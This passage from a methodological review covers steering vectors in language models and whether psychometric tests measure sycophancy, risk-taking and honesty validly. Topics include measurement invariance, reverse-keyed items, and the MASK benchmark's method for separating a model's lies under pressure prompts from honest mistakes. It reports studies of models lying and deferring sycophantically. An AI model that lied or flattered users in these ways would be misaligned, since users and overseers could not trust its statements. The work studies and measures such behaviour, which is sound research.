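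*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derived vectors by matching a model's activations to preferences inferred from its own behaviour. These vectors were consistently better than contrastive vectors at steering risky decisions, perceptions of risk and written text about risky events. This suggests that a failure by CAA-style vectors shouldn't count as a failure of steering in general. The result doesn't contradict the gap between self-reports and choices, because none of these outcomes is a self-description.

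A poor test could also hide a disposition that underlies both self-reports and choices. The balloon task is a doubtful indicator in these models because valid answers received only about 4% of the probability and the score ignored the rest. Even in people, broad personality questionnaires predict particular choices poorly.

Answers to more specific questions correlate better with behaviour than Big Five scores do, at least under favourable conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, for example whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Big Five scores correlated at 0.07 at most. Including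 a fourth task, on implicit bias, lowers the average for the specific questions to 0.25.

Much of this agreement disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

For sycophancy, the reason seems to be that answering the questions changed what the model did next. Its self-reports correlated fairly well across the two set-ups (0.59), but its sycophantic behaviour didn't (−0.02). Asking a model about sycophancy and then testing it in the same conversation could therefore create the convergence that a steering study is meant to detect. The correlations also compare different settings of the same model, such as its temperature and system prompt. If those settings hardly change a disposition, there is little real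 variation to detect in separate conversations.

Self-reports can fail to match behaviour even when the questionnaire is written for language models rather than for people. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things that language models do, including sycophantic agreement and needless refusal. Self-reports and behaviour converged on only one of the resulting traits, verbosity.

For risk-taking, the evidence suggests that the vectors tested so far don't act on one general disposition. It gives much weaker support to the claim that no such disposition exists, because the prompts affected both choices and self-reports. The steering study tested one trait in four fairly small models and measured behaviour by single decisions.

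### What standard is fair?

People's answers about risk don't match their choices very well either. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from surveys of 579,114 people. Two measures of stated willingness to take risks correlated at 0.41 on average, and two behavioural tasks at 0.20. Measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or less.

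If one disposition explained all these correlations, and measures of the same kind reflected it about equally strongly, we would expect a correlation of √(0.41 × 0.20) = 0.29 between a statement of willingness and a task. The actual correlation is about a third of that, so risk-taking may not be a single disposition in people either.

Common-method variance probably accounts for some of the agreement among statements of willingness, but not all of it. Bagaïni and colleagues also examined people's reports of how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking, and these had little correlation with stated willingness even though both are self-reports. Random error also explains little of the pattern. Behavioural tasks were far less reliable than statements of willingness (0.25 against 0.61), but differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the correlations.

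So we shouldn't expect a vector to move choices as much as self-reports. We can use the human figures to estimate roughly how much less to expect. A correlation of 0.41 between two statements implies that each has a loading of √0.41 = 0.64 on the disposition they share. If a task's correlation with a statement is 0.1, the task's loading on that disposition is 0.1/0.64 = 0.16, a quarter as large. The trait vectors in the risk-taking study had median effects of 6.6 and 8.9 on self-reports, so we might expect effects of about 1.6 and 2.2 on choices, both below the threshold of 3.5.

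By this standard, the result of 0 cells out of 40 looks less damning, but the observed medians, 0.7 and 0.4, are still well below what the human data would suggest. The comparison is approximate because variation between people and variation between random directions are different units. Correlations between people are also a doubtful guide to the effects of an intervention, as with loneliness and life satisfaction.

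The fair standard also depends on the claim. If a company wants a model to place smaller bets in one trading system, it should measure the bets in that system, and the model's questionnaire answers hardly matter. A claim that steering made a model more cautious in general requires evidence from at least two tasks with different structures, so a vector that works on the card task but not the balloon task fails regardless of the questionnaire results. For sycophancy, a researcher could test whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure and whether it praises a poor essay, then ask it in a separate conversation how it would respond in each situation. As with side effects, she should predict the size of each change before steering, because otherwise she could blame any mismatch on the loadings.

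## Does the test still measure the same thing after steering?

Any prediction about how far a score should move assumes that the loadings (how strongly each question's score depends on the trait) stay the same, but steering may change them too. A question that reveals a lot about a model's deference before steering may reveal nothing about it afterwards. The difference between the two scores would then not be a reliable measure of how much the model's deference changed.

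Psychologists face this problem when they give one questionnaire to men and women, or to speakers of two languages. The standard definition of a fair comparison comes from William Meredith, who published it in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models. A score X has measurement invariance if

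F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here ξ is the amount of the construct, g is the group a respondent belongs to, and F is the probability distribution of scores. In a steering study, the groups are the steered and unsteered runs. Their average scores can differ, since steering is supposed to lower ξ, but two runs with the same ξ should have the same probability of getting any given score.

### Three levels of invariance

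Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers check the definition indirectly. They fit the measurement model, x_j = τ_j + λ_jξ + ε_j, to both groups and then require more and more of it to match:

- Configural invariance means that the same items depend on the same constructs in both groups, though perhaps by different amounts. It lets a researcher say that the test has the same structure in both, but not compare any numbers.
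- Metric invariance adds equal loadings. A one-unit change in the construct then moves each item equally in both groups, so the researcher can compare relationships, such as how strongly sycophancy goes with praise before and after steering.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. A difference between the groups' average scores then reflects a difference in the construct.

A stricter version also requires equal error variances. After each step, the researcher checks whether the new requirement makes the model fit the data noticeably worse. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) explains the rule of thumb that a change in CFI of more than 0.01 counts against the stricter model.

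The claim that steering made a model less sycophantic is usually a comparison of averages, so it requires scalar invariance. Checking only the loadings can miss serious bias. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (2010) reanalysed a study of an IQ test and ethnic minorities in which the test had seemed only slightly biased, and found severe bias once the analysis included the intercepts.

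### A worked example

In this invented example, a test of sycophancy has three items, each scored by how strongly the model answers "yes", with loadings of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. The table compares a real fall of 2 in sycophancy with a new habit of saying "no" that lowers every score by 1.5.

| The user asks whether... | Loading | Sycophancy falls by 2 | New habit of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a false claim is right | 1.0 | −2 | −1.5 |
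| a weak essay is ready to submit | 0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| an unwise purchase is a good idea | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Average of the three | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| a colleague who disputes the false claim is right | −0.75 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Both explanations give the same average across the three items, so a study that reports only the average can't distinguish them. If sycophancy fell, the items with higher loadings should drop more, and each item's change divided by its loading should be −2. The habit instead lowers all three items by the same amount.

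Noise could easily hide the difference between drops of 1 and 1.5. The item about the colleague distinguishes the two explanations much more clearly. It is reverse-keyed, because siding with the user means denying that the colleague is right. A less sycophantic model should therefore say "yes" to it more often, while a model with a habit of saying "no" will say "yes" less often. The two predicted changes are 3 points apart.

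Even all four items can't settle everything. Each item's change has two possible sources:

Δx_j = Δτ_j + λ_j Δξ.

Suppose steering didn't change sycophancy but lowered the first three intercepts by 2, 1.5 and 1 and raised the last by 1.5. The scores would change exactly as if sycophancy had fallen by 2. This could happen if the steering vector acts most strongly on questions that resemble the examples used to build it, and those questions also have the highest loadings. More replies to the same questions wouldn't tell us which had happened, because there are only four score changes to explain and five unknowns: the four intercept shifts and the shift in sycophancy.

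To get an answer, the researcher has to assume that some items, called anchor items, kept their intercepts. The result can depend heavily on which ones she chooses. Suppose the habit is the real explanation and she doesn't know it. With the false-claim item as the anchor, she would conclude that sycophancy fell by 1.5/1.0 = 1.5. The purchase item would give a fall of 1.5/0.5 = 3, and the colleague item a *rise* of 1.5/0.75 = 2.

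Disagreement between anchors is therefore a useful warning. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) follows the usual rule that researchers can compare averages under partial invariance if at least two intercepts per construct stay the same. But two anchors can agree and both be wrong if their intercepts shifted in proportion to their loadings, so researchers also need a reason to believe the anchors' intercepts didn't shift.

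A good anchor for sycophancy would be an item that the suspected habit of saying "no" can't easily affect. For example, a user could give his own estimate of a city's population and ask for the model's. The score would be how far the model's estimate moves toward his, which the habit shouldn't change much. True statements like Buchan's can expose the habit, but their loading on sycophancy is about zero, so they can't show how much sycophancy fell and can't serve as anchors.

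### Interventions change tests of people too

Loadings and intercepts can also change in experiments on people. *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance* (Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen, 2005) studies the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group can impair their performance. It treats experimental conditions as groups, as a steering study would.

In the first experiment, 295 Dutch high school students took three short tests of numerical, abstract and verbal reasoning. For about half of them, chosen at random, the booklet called each test an "intelligence test" and asked about the student's ethnic background beforehand. The minority students' average scores were about the same either way, so comparing averages would have shown no effect on them.

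The numerical test did not measure the same thing in minority students under stereotype threat as it did in the other three groups. Its loading on general ability was 0.04 for these students, compared with 0.92 for the others, and ability explained about 0.1% of the variation in their scores instead of 30%. Wicherts and colleagues suggest that threat lowered the scores of abler students and slightly raised those of less able students, so the effects cancelled in the average. This result comes from only 73 students and three tests. With so few tests, an effect on the other two would be hard to distinguish from an effect on the numerical one.

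They also reanalysed an experiment in which some students read that a mathematics test had shown gender differences. Compared with men of the same estimated ability, women who read this scored 1.33 points lower on a difficult test and 2.17 points higher on an easy one. After allowing for both differences, they could compare men's and women's ability on only one test, which measured persistence at mental arithmetic. A steering study with three items, two of them biased, would likewise have only one item left for comparing the model with and without steering.

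Not every such intervention breaks invariance. When Wicherts and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 86 Black and 86 White participants, invariance mostly held, though the sample may have been too small to detect violations. They also note that attempts to find stereotype threat in real exams and simulated job selection had mostly failed. Their study is more useful here for demonstrating the method than for estimating how common the effect is.

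Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment changes how patients judge their own health, a change they call response shift. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, describe three kinds, each matching a change in the measurement model. The table gives their examples, from cancer patients before and after chemotherapy, and a possible equivalent in steering.

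| Type | What changes | In patients | In a steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Intercept | Patients get used to nausea and rate the same nausea lower | The model says "no" more readily at every level of deference |
| Reprioritization | Loading | Anxiety becomes a more important part of mental health | Deference affects praise more and factual answers less |
| Reconceptualization | Which construct an item reflects | Answers about relations at work begin to reflect physical health | Answers about false claims begin to reflect a tendency to refuse |

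Frans Oort set out a method for separating response shifts from real change in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (2005). As Verdam and colleagues explain it, the researcher first finds a measurement model that fits the data, then requires all the loadings and intercepts to be the same before and after treatment. If the fit gets worse, she looks for the items responsible and lets their parameters differ. She compares the construct itself only after these steps. The overall test comes first because checking dozens of parameters one by one would produce false alarms. Verdam and colleagues also warn that finding a changed parameter doesn't show why it changed, so the researcher needs a plausible account of why the treatment would have changed it.

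Part of this is easier to check with a steered model than with a patient. Patients age, learn and remember their earlier answers between two questionnaires, but a researcher can run a model from the same starting point with and without the steering vector, so that nothing else differs.

A treatment can also affect some items more than others. An antidepressant that lifts mood but disturbs sleep, for instance, would improve one answer on a depression scale and worsen another. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and Eriksson, 2024) modelled such differences with data from 24 trials that used a 17-item scale. In its simulations, ignoring the differences made standard errors as much as 50% too small.

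A test contains only some of the items it could have contained. If a vector's effect varies between items with a standard deviation of σ, a test with J items has an extra standard error of σ/√J. With σ = 1 point and 20 items, that is 0.22 points. Sampling more replies to each item wouldn't reduce this error, but adding new items would.

### Who are the respondents?

A loading describes how an item's score changes as the construct changes, so estimating it requires respondents who differ in the construct. Psychologists can recruit a few hundred people, but a model answering one prompt is a single respondent, and it isn't obvious what would count as a second one.

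Sühr and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Some researchers treat a model as an individual and others as a population. Lin says invariance doesn't apply to a study of a single model, but comparisons between models, versions of a model or sets of prompts may require it. A steered model resembles a new version, so the requirement seems reasonable here too. The researcher still has to choose a source of variation, and each source has its own problems.

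Random sampling is the simplest way to get varied answers from a model. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, keeping its earlier answers in view. One item, about being inventive, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for a sample of 470 people, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to the item and 36% in people's. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out.

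Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality. But repeated runs of one model probably hardly differ in open-mindedness. If so, most of the variation is noise, and even an excellent item would have a low loading. For the same reason, comparing a steered model's loadings with an unsteered model's, each computed from repeated runs, would mostly compare noise.

Giving the model different personas, such as a timid clerk in one run and a blunt engineer in the next, provides more variation. However, a persona may overpower the steering vector. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found vectors that reliably changed a model's answers to personality questions, but adding a character description to the prompt eliminated the effect. An invariance test with those prompts would pass because the vector had no effect.

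Varying the wording of the prompt avoids this problem but introduces unwanted variation. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters, changing the persona's wording, the instructions, the items and the option symbols without changing their meaning. In most models, new instructions or symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. For many items, such superficial changes explained more of the variation than the difference between personas did. If the symbols affect the answers to several items, a factor analysis may find a "trait" that is really a response to formatting.

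The last option is to use many different models. But models don't share an activation space, so each one needs its own steering vector, and the steered group would receive dozens of different treatments. The items might also measure different things in different models. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a prompt measuring uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

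For sycophancy, the best choice may be to vary the pressure to please. The user could mention the claim in passing, say that he has published a book about it, or object twice to a correction. This should change how much the model defers without giving it a new character. Researchers can then test whether pressure changes the model's answers to each item in the same way with and without steering. This is narrower than testing for invariance across everything a model might do, but it is close to what most sycophancy researchers want to know.

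Repeated runs of a model aren't separate respondents. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked most of their models 225 questions about values, 30 times each, at a temperature of 0, where replies barely vary. Treating each model's 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### Models agree with opposite statements

Reverse-keyed items are especially important when testing language models, because models respond to them very differently from the way people do. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire. Its neuroticism items include forward-keyed ones such as "I worry about things" and reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool".

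They describe a respondent with two numbers, a trait θ and a bias b toward one end of the scale. If m is the scale's midpoint, the average answers are

forward-keyed items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + b.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. The covariance between the averages across respondents is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation means that respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and a positive one means the opposite.

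The correlations for the five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed above 0.5 without them. The result also held when Meyer and colleagues left out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, which models sometimes misread.

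These shares don't prove that models lack traits. Training may have made the models similar in the trait, and even a moderate bias would then account for most of the remaining differences. But the bias is also larger in models than in people. Its average size was 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in proprietary ones such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Most steering studies use open-weight models, where the bias is larger, because steering requires access to a model's activations. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones.

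The two averages also give an estimate for each model:

trait = m + (forward − reverse)/2

bias = (forward + reverse)/2 − m.

A steering study can apply these formulas before and after steering. In this invented example, the scale runs from 1 to 5, so m = 3.

| | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Steering lowers the trait | 3 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
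| Steering adds a habit of disagreeing | 3 | 1.5 | 3.75 | −0.75 |

If the test had only forward-keyed items, the two steered models would look the same. The formulas assume that the bias affects forward- and reverse-keyed items equally and that all items have equally strong loadings, so they are a first check and don't replace the full measurement model.

Meyer and colleagues also examined 29 scales and tasks, including tests of risk-taking. The models' answers looked more consistent on tests with fewer reverse-keyed items. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95. Tests with almost no reversed items had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally consider very good. On tests that balanced reversed and ordinary items, consistency fell to about zero. Behavioural tasks had the same problem, for example when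 the risky option always had the same label.

A study without reverse-keyed items can pass a test of measurement invariance and still reach the wrong conclusion. If all the items measure a habit of agreeing, and measure it equally well before and after steering, the loadings and intercepts will match. The researcher will correctly conclude that the construct fell, but will mistake the habit of agreeing for the trait the items were meant to measure.

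### Floors, ceilings and the ends of the scale

The linear measurement model assumes that a score can always move further, but the probability of a "yes" can't go below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for right-or-wrong and yes-or-no questions, uses a curve instead:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ξ − b))).

Here a is how sensitive the item is to the construct, much like a loading, and b is the level of the construct at which the respondent says "yes" half the time. If a = 1, a fall in ξ from 0 to −2 lowers the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 12% on an item with b = 0, but only from 99.3% to 95.3% on one with b = −5. A linear model would give the two items very different loadings, even though steering changed only the construct.

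A researcher can treat answers on a rating scale as reflecting a continuous inclination, with a threshold between each answer and the next. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that as steering strength increased, the model moved from one answer to the next at unequal intervals. A change from 2 to 3 may therefore require much more steering than a change from 3 to 4. Lin recommends checking that the thresholds are invariant before comparing average ratings.

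An intervention can also change how a model uses the rating scale. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer a personality questionnaire as each of 100 personas. The original model chose the most extreme ratings, 1 or 5, in 29.8% of its answers. This rose to 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code. If steering had a similar effect, a persona that used to answer 4 might answer 5, and one that used to answer 2 might answer 1. The differences between personas would then double, and so would the loadings, even if no persona had changed in the trait.

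Item response models can detect such changes in language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared test questions in English with their translations, using anchor items to correct for overall differences between languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in a set of school math problems and 31.8% of those in MMLU had a significantly different difficulty in another language. Across all items, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Since translation can affect difficulty this much, it seems unsafe to assume that a steering vector leaves the difficulty of every item unchanged.

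### Has anyone tested invariance under steering?

No published study seems to have formally tested measurement invariance between steered and unsteered runs. Hsu and colleagues' comparison of steering effects with students' traits comes closest, but it doesn't estimate loadings or intercepts.

Formal tests on language models have compared groups other than steered and unsteered models. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a model simulate men and women answering a questionnaire. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.954 with no equality requirements and 0.953 with equal loadings, but fell to 0.932 with equal intercepts. That last drop is twice what the usual rule allows. The paper still counts its prediction of invariance as supported, though it describes the evidence for equal intercepts (scalar invariance) as limited. A steering study with this result would have good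 grounds for comparing relationships between variables, but little basis for comparing average scores.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), no language model's answers fitted a standard model of human personality, so language models and people could not be compared within a common structure. *Plausible but Not Valid* examined 37 models as substitutes for survey respondents. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as separate traits, compared with 33% (4 of 12) in people. It also found that a common measure of similarity between two sets of loadings could exceed its usual threshold by chance, so matching loadings in steered and unsteered runs may be weaker evidence than they look.

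A formal test under steering is feasible. A researcher would write perhaps a dozen items, half of them reverse-keyed and at least two intended as anchors, and present each in a few hundred situations that put different amounts of pressure on the model, both with and without the vector. She would then fit an ordinal model to the paired answers, following Oort's order. Repeating this with control directions that cause the same disturbance would show whether any violation is specific to the vector.

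If the items don't fit a sensible measurement model in the unsteered runs, the test has no sound measurement for steering to preserve, and the researcher should fix it before comparing steered and unsteered runs.

### Does invariance ask too much?

Researchers who compare cultures have argued for years about how much invariance they need, a dispute that Didenko and colleagues summarize. Christian Welzel and colleagues, among others, consider exact invariance too restrictive for useful comparisons. Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Welzel created a widely used index of "emancipative values", but Sokolov found that only one of its components was invariant across countries. If researchers had insisted on invariance, they could not have used the index to compare countries.

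In *GYROval*, Didenko and colleagues test a weaker requirement, that 20 language models keep roughly the same order on two dimensions of values when the topic, role, language or temperature changes. The order was fairly stable even where the scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A stable order is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't help much with steering, where the researcher compares a model with itself and the size of the score matters.

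*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) raises a different objection, calling it "trivial and irrelevant" to interpret invariance as a sign of a model's capability. This is a reasonable criticism of studies that treat humanlike loadings as an achievement. It doesn't apply to a steering study, which needs invariance only to make two scores comparable, whether or not the loadings resemble people's.

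The critics are right that exact invariance is almost never true. With enough data, any test will detect some trivial difference between two groups, and a language model can supply as much data as anyone wants. It makes more sense to ask whether the violations are large enough to explain the result. In the worked example, the three forward-keyed items fell by an average of 1.5, with an average loading of 0.75, which implies that sycophancy fell by 1.5/0.75 = 2. Suppose we estimate from the anchors and reverse-keyed items that steering lowered the intercepts by at most 0.3. Then the change in sycophancy accounts for at least 1.2 points of the drop, so sycophancy fell by at least 1.2/0.75 = 1.6. If the intercepts could have fallen by 1.5, the data would be consistent with no change in sycophancy.

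There is also reason to be stricter about steering than about comparisons between cultures, because the bias from steering may not cancel out across items. Some survey items may favour one country and some another, so part of the bias can cancel out over a long questionnaire. A steering vector acts on every item, and one built from answers that begin with "No" will tend to push all the answers in the same direction.

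Finally, a violation can be desirable. Verdam and colleagues note that a response shift is often a benefit of treatment, as when patients learn to live with an illness. Steering might similarly leave a model just as eager to please but stop that eagerness from affecting its factual answers. The loadings of the factual items would then fall to zero while those of the praise items stayed the same. Users would get more accurate answers, and the researcher could report this improvement without claiming that the model had become less deferential in general.

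## Does an honesty intervention change honesty or accuracy?

An early steering result seemed to connect sycophancy with falsehood. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a 2023 post, built a steering vector in much the same way as CAA, using 5,000 questions in which a user describes himself and his opinions and then asks whether the model agrees with a claim. The post tested the vector in Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions and superstitions. Adding the vector lowered the score, and subtracting it raised the score. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model with the vector added replied "The answer is, of course, China." With the vector subtracted, it correctly called the answer "a bit of a mystery".

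The post concludes that sycophancy about opinions and untruthfulness about facts share a direction in the model's activations. Its title describes the improvement as "honesty", but TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, not whether the model is honest.

### Honest but wrong, accurate but deceptive

A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

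| | Says Canberra | Says Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is Canberra | Honest and accurate | Dishonest and inaccurate |
| Believes it is Sydney | Dishonest but accurate | Honest but inaccurate |

An accuracy test measures whether a model's answers are correct, but not whether the model believes them. If a model honestly answered that Australia's capital is Sydney, and a developer then taught it that the capital is Canberra, its score would rise without any change in its honesty. Making a model more honest can even lower its accuracy. A model that believes the answer is Sydney but has been told to lie might say "Canberra", and steering it with an honesty vector would make it say "Sydney".

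Calibration, candour and refusal are easy to confuse with honesty and accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely are true. Candour means volunteering what the listener would want to know. A car dealer who answers every question truthfully but never mentions the failing brakes is honest in the narrow sense but not candid. Refusal means declining to answer, which avoids lying but tells the user nothing.

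### What can TruthfulQA show?

TruthfulQA was a sensible test because many of its questions have a popular wrong answer, and a model may have learned both that answer and the right one. The post suggested that a model might store one basic picture of the world, plus a record of how various people's opinions differ from it. If so, reducing the influence of those opinions on the model should bring its answers closer to the basic picture. The results fit this theory, but also several others.

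The vector may have changed how much the model hedges. The post prints nine TruthfulQA questions with steered answers. For three of them, the correct answer is that the origin is unclear, that no composer is on record or that the Bible doesn't specify. A vector that made the model hedge on everything would do well on these three. A researcher could test for this by adding questions with definite, well-known answers, on which hedging would lower the model's score.

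A commenter on the post suggested that TruthfulQA questions often have two salient answers, the popular one and the literally true one, so almost any disturbance might move a model from one to the other. The commenter asked for controls using vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as love and hate. They also asked for a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, which would give less credit to evasive answers.

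Another commenter suggested that the vector might control how much the model uses earlier text, because the user's self-description comes before the question in the prompts used to derive the vector. A model that ignored the description would look less sycophantic without being more honest. The author thought this unlikely, because the vector pointed towards the model's internal directions for words like "agree" and away from those for "truth" and "honesty". Steering also changed the model's stated preference between sounding nice and being correct. But both results are mostly evidence about word associations and self-description, and in the risk-taking experiments self-descriptions changed while choices stayed the same.

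A direct test would replace the user's opinion with information the model should use. If a user mentions a nut allergy and then asks for a recipe, a less sycophantic model should still leave out the nuts. This confound is a better explanation for the post's sycophancy results than for its TruthfulQA results, because the TruthfulQA questions printed in the post don't describe the user.

The link between sycophancy and accuracy also seems weak or absent in some models, such as Llama 2 7B Chat (Pres et al.) and Qwen (Luo et al.). Even a reliable link wouldn't show a change in honesty, because TruthfulQA doesn't measure what the model believes. According to the post, Llama 2 7B got some questions wrong simply because it didn't know the answer.

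### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured belief and statement separately. They define lying as making a statement one doesn't believe in order to get someone else to believe it. Each of their 1,500 examples is about one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

1. The model gets a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to lie. Some prompts ask for text that could mislead its readers, such as a press statement.
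2. The model gets a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also gets two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as its belief.
3. An AI judge converts every reply into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%". Ren and colleagues found that asking a judge directly whether a statement contradicted a belief was unreliable.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

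The model may also avoid committing to an answer under pressure, which Ren and colleagues record as "evasive", or give inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, which they record as "no belief". They count neither as a lie. Their hand labels agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of 150 examples.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This is evidence that the honesty measure has discriminant validity, since it would have risen with accuracy if it were measuring knowledge.

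The honesty score can be misleading, though, because it is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model didn't lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of examples and so scores 86.9%, while the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%. But Claude gave an explicitly honest answer in 47.6% of cases and Llama in only 13.9%. Llama probably had few consistent beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded the "no belief" cases, the correlation between training computation and honesty became weaker but stayed negative.

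### Steering results on MASK

Ren and colleagues tried two interventions on Llama 2. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% in the 7B model and 8.8% in the 13B model. A method called LoRRA, which trains small additions to the model so that its activations resemble those under an honest prompt, raised the score by 6.6% in the 7B model and 13.1% in the 13B model.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues got much larger gains in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They built their vector from 50 scenarios in which the model plays an assistant that has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Paired prompts differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

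They applied the vector in three ways. The first adds the same amount at every token, as CAA does. The other two change activations only when they fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves them to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, along with Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

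| Method | Honesty, Llama | MMLU, Llama | Honesty, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% | 63.2% |
| Fixed addition | 77.1% | about 69% | 78.8% |
| Move to target | 81.2% | 65.8% | 78.4% |
| Reflect | 75.5% | 78.9% | 76.0% |

In Llama, the method with the highest honesty score also lost the most knowledge, while reflection achieved most of the gain and lost only about 3 points on MMLU. In Qwen, neither selective method lost more than about 2.5 points, so lost knowledge probably isn't the main reason for the higher honesty scores.

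The gains also depended on the scenario. They were largest when the pressure prompt concerned widely known facts or facts stated in the prompt, and smaller when it pressured the model to invent statistics. Herbster and colleagues' training scenarios also state the facts in the prompt, so part of the difference may come from how closely each scenario resembles the training scenarios.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering over many layers. The strength at layer ℓ follows a bell curve with its peak at layer μ and a width of σ:

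α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²).

This raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. In two Qwen models, steering a single layer lowered honesty (from 27.0% to 24.4% and from 23.4% to 20.9%), while the bell curve raised it to 33.9% and 30.1%. In Mistral 7B, however, steering a single layer worked better, with 40.7% honesty compared with 32.9% for the bell curve. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported results for the whole benchmark, so the gains may be slightly inflated. They also compared the bell curve with a random spread of the same total strength over the layers, which tests where to steer but not whether a different direction would have worked as well.

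Góral and colleagues' percentages aren't comparable with Herbster and colleagues', because the two studies seem to have used different scores. For Llama 3.3 70B, Ren and colleagues found explicitly honest answers in 24.7% of cases and lies in 44.9%, so 1 − P(lie), which counts evasions as honest, was 55.1%. Herbster and colleagues' starting point of 53.6% is close to that 55.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, Góral and colleagues started at 20.8%, which is close to the 18.8% of explicitly honest answers that Ren and colleagues found for that model and far from its 1 − P(lie) of 76.5%.

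### Different changes behind the same gain

The choice of score matters because each one can improve for the wrong reason. In this invented example, steering changes a model's results on 100 MASK questions in four ways.

| What steering does | Honest | Lie | Evasive | No belief | 1 − P(lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 55% |
| Turns lies into honest answers | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 80% |
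| Turns lies into evasions | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 80% |
| Makes beliefs inconsistent | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 80% |
| Turns evasions into honest answers | 40 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 55% |

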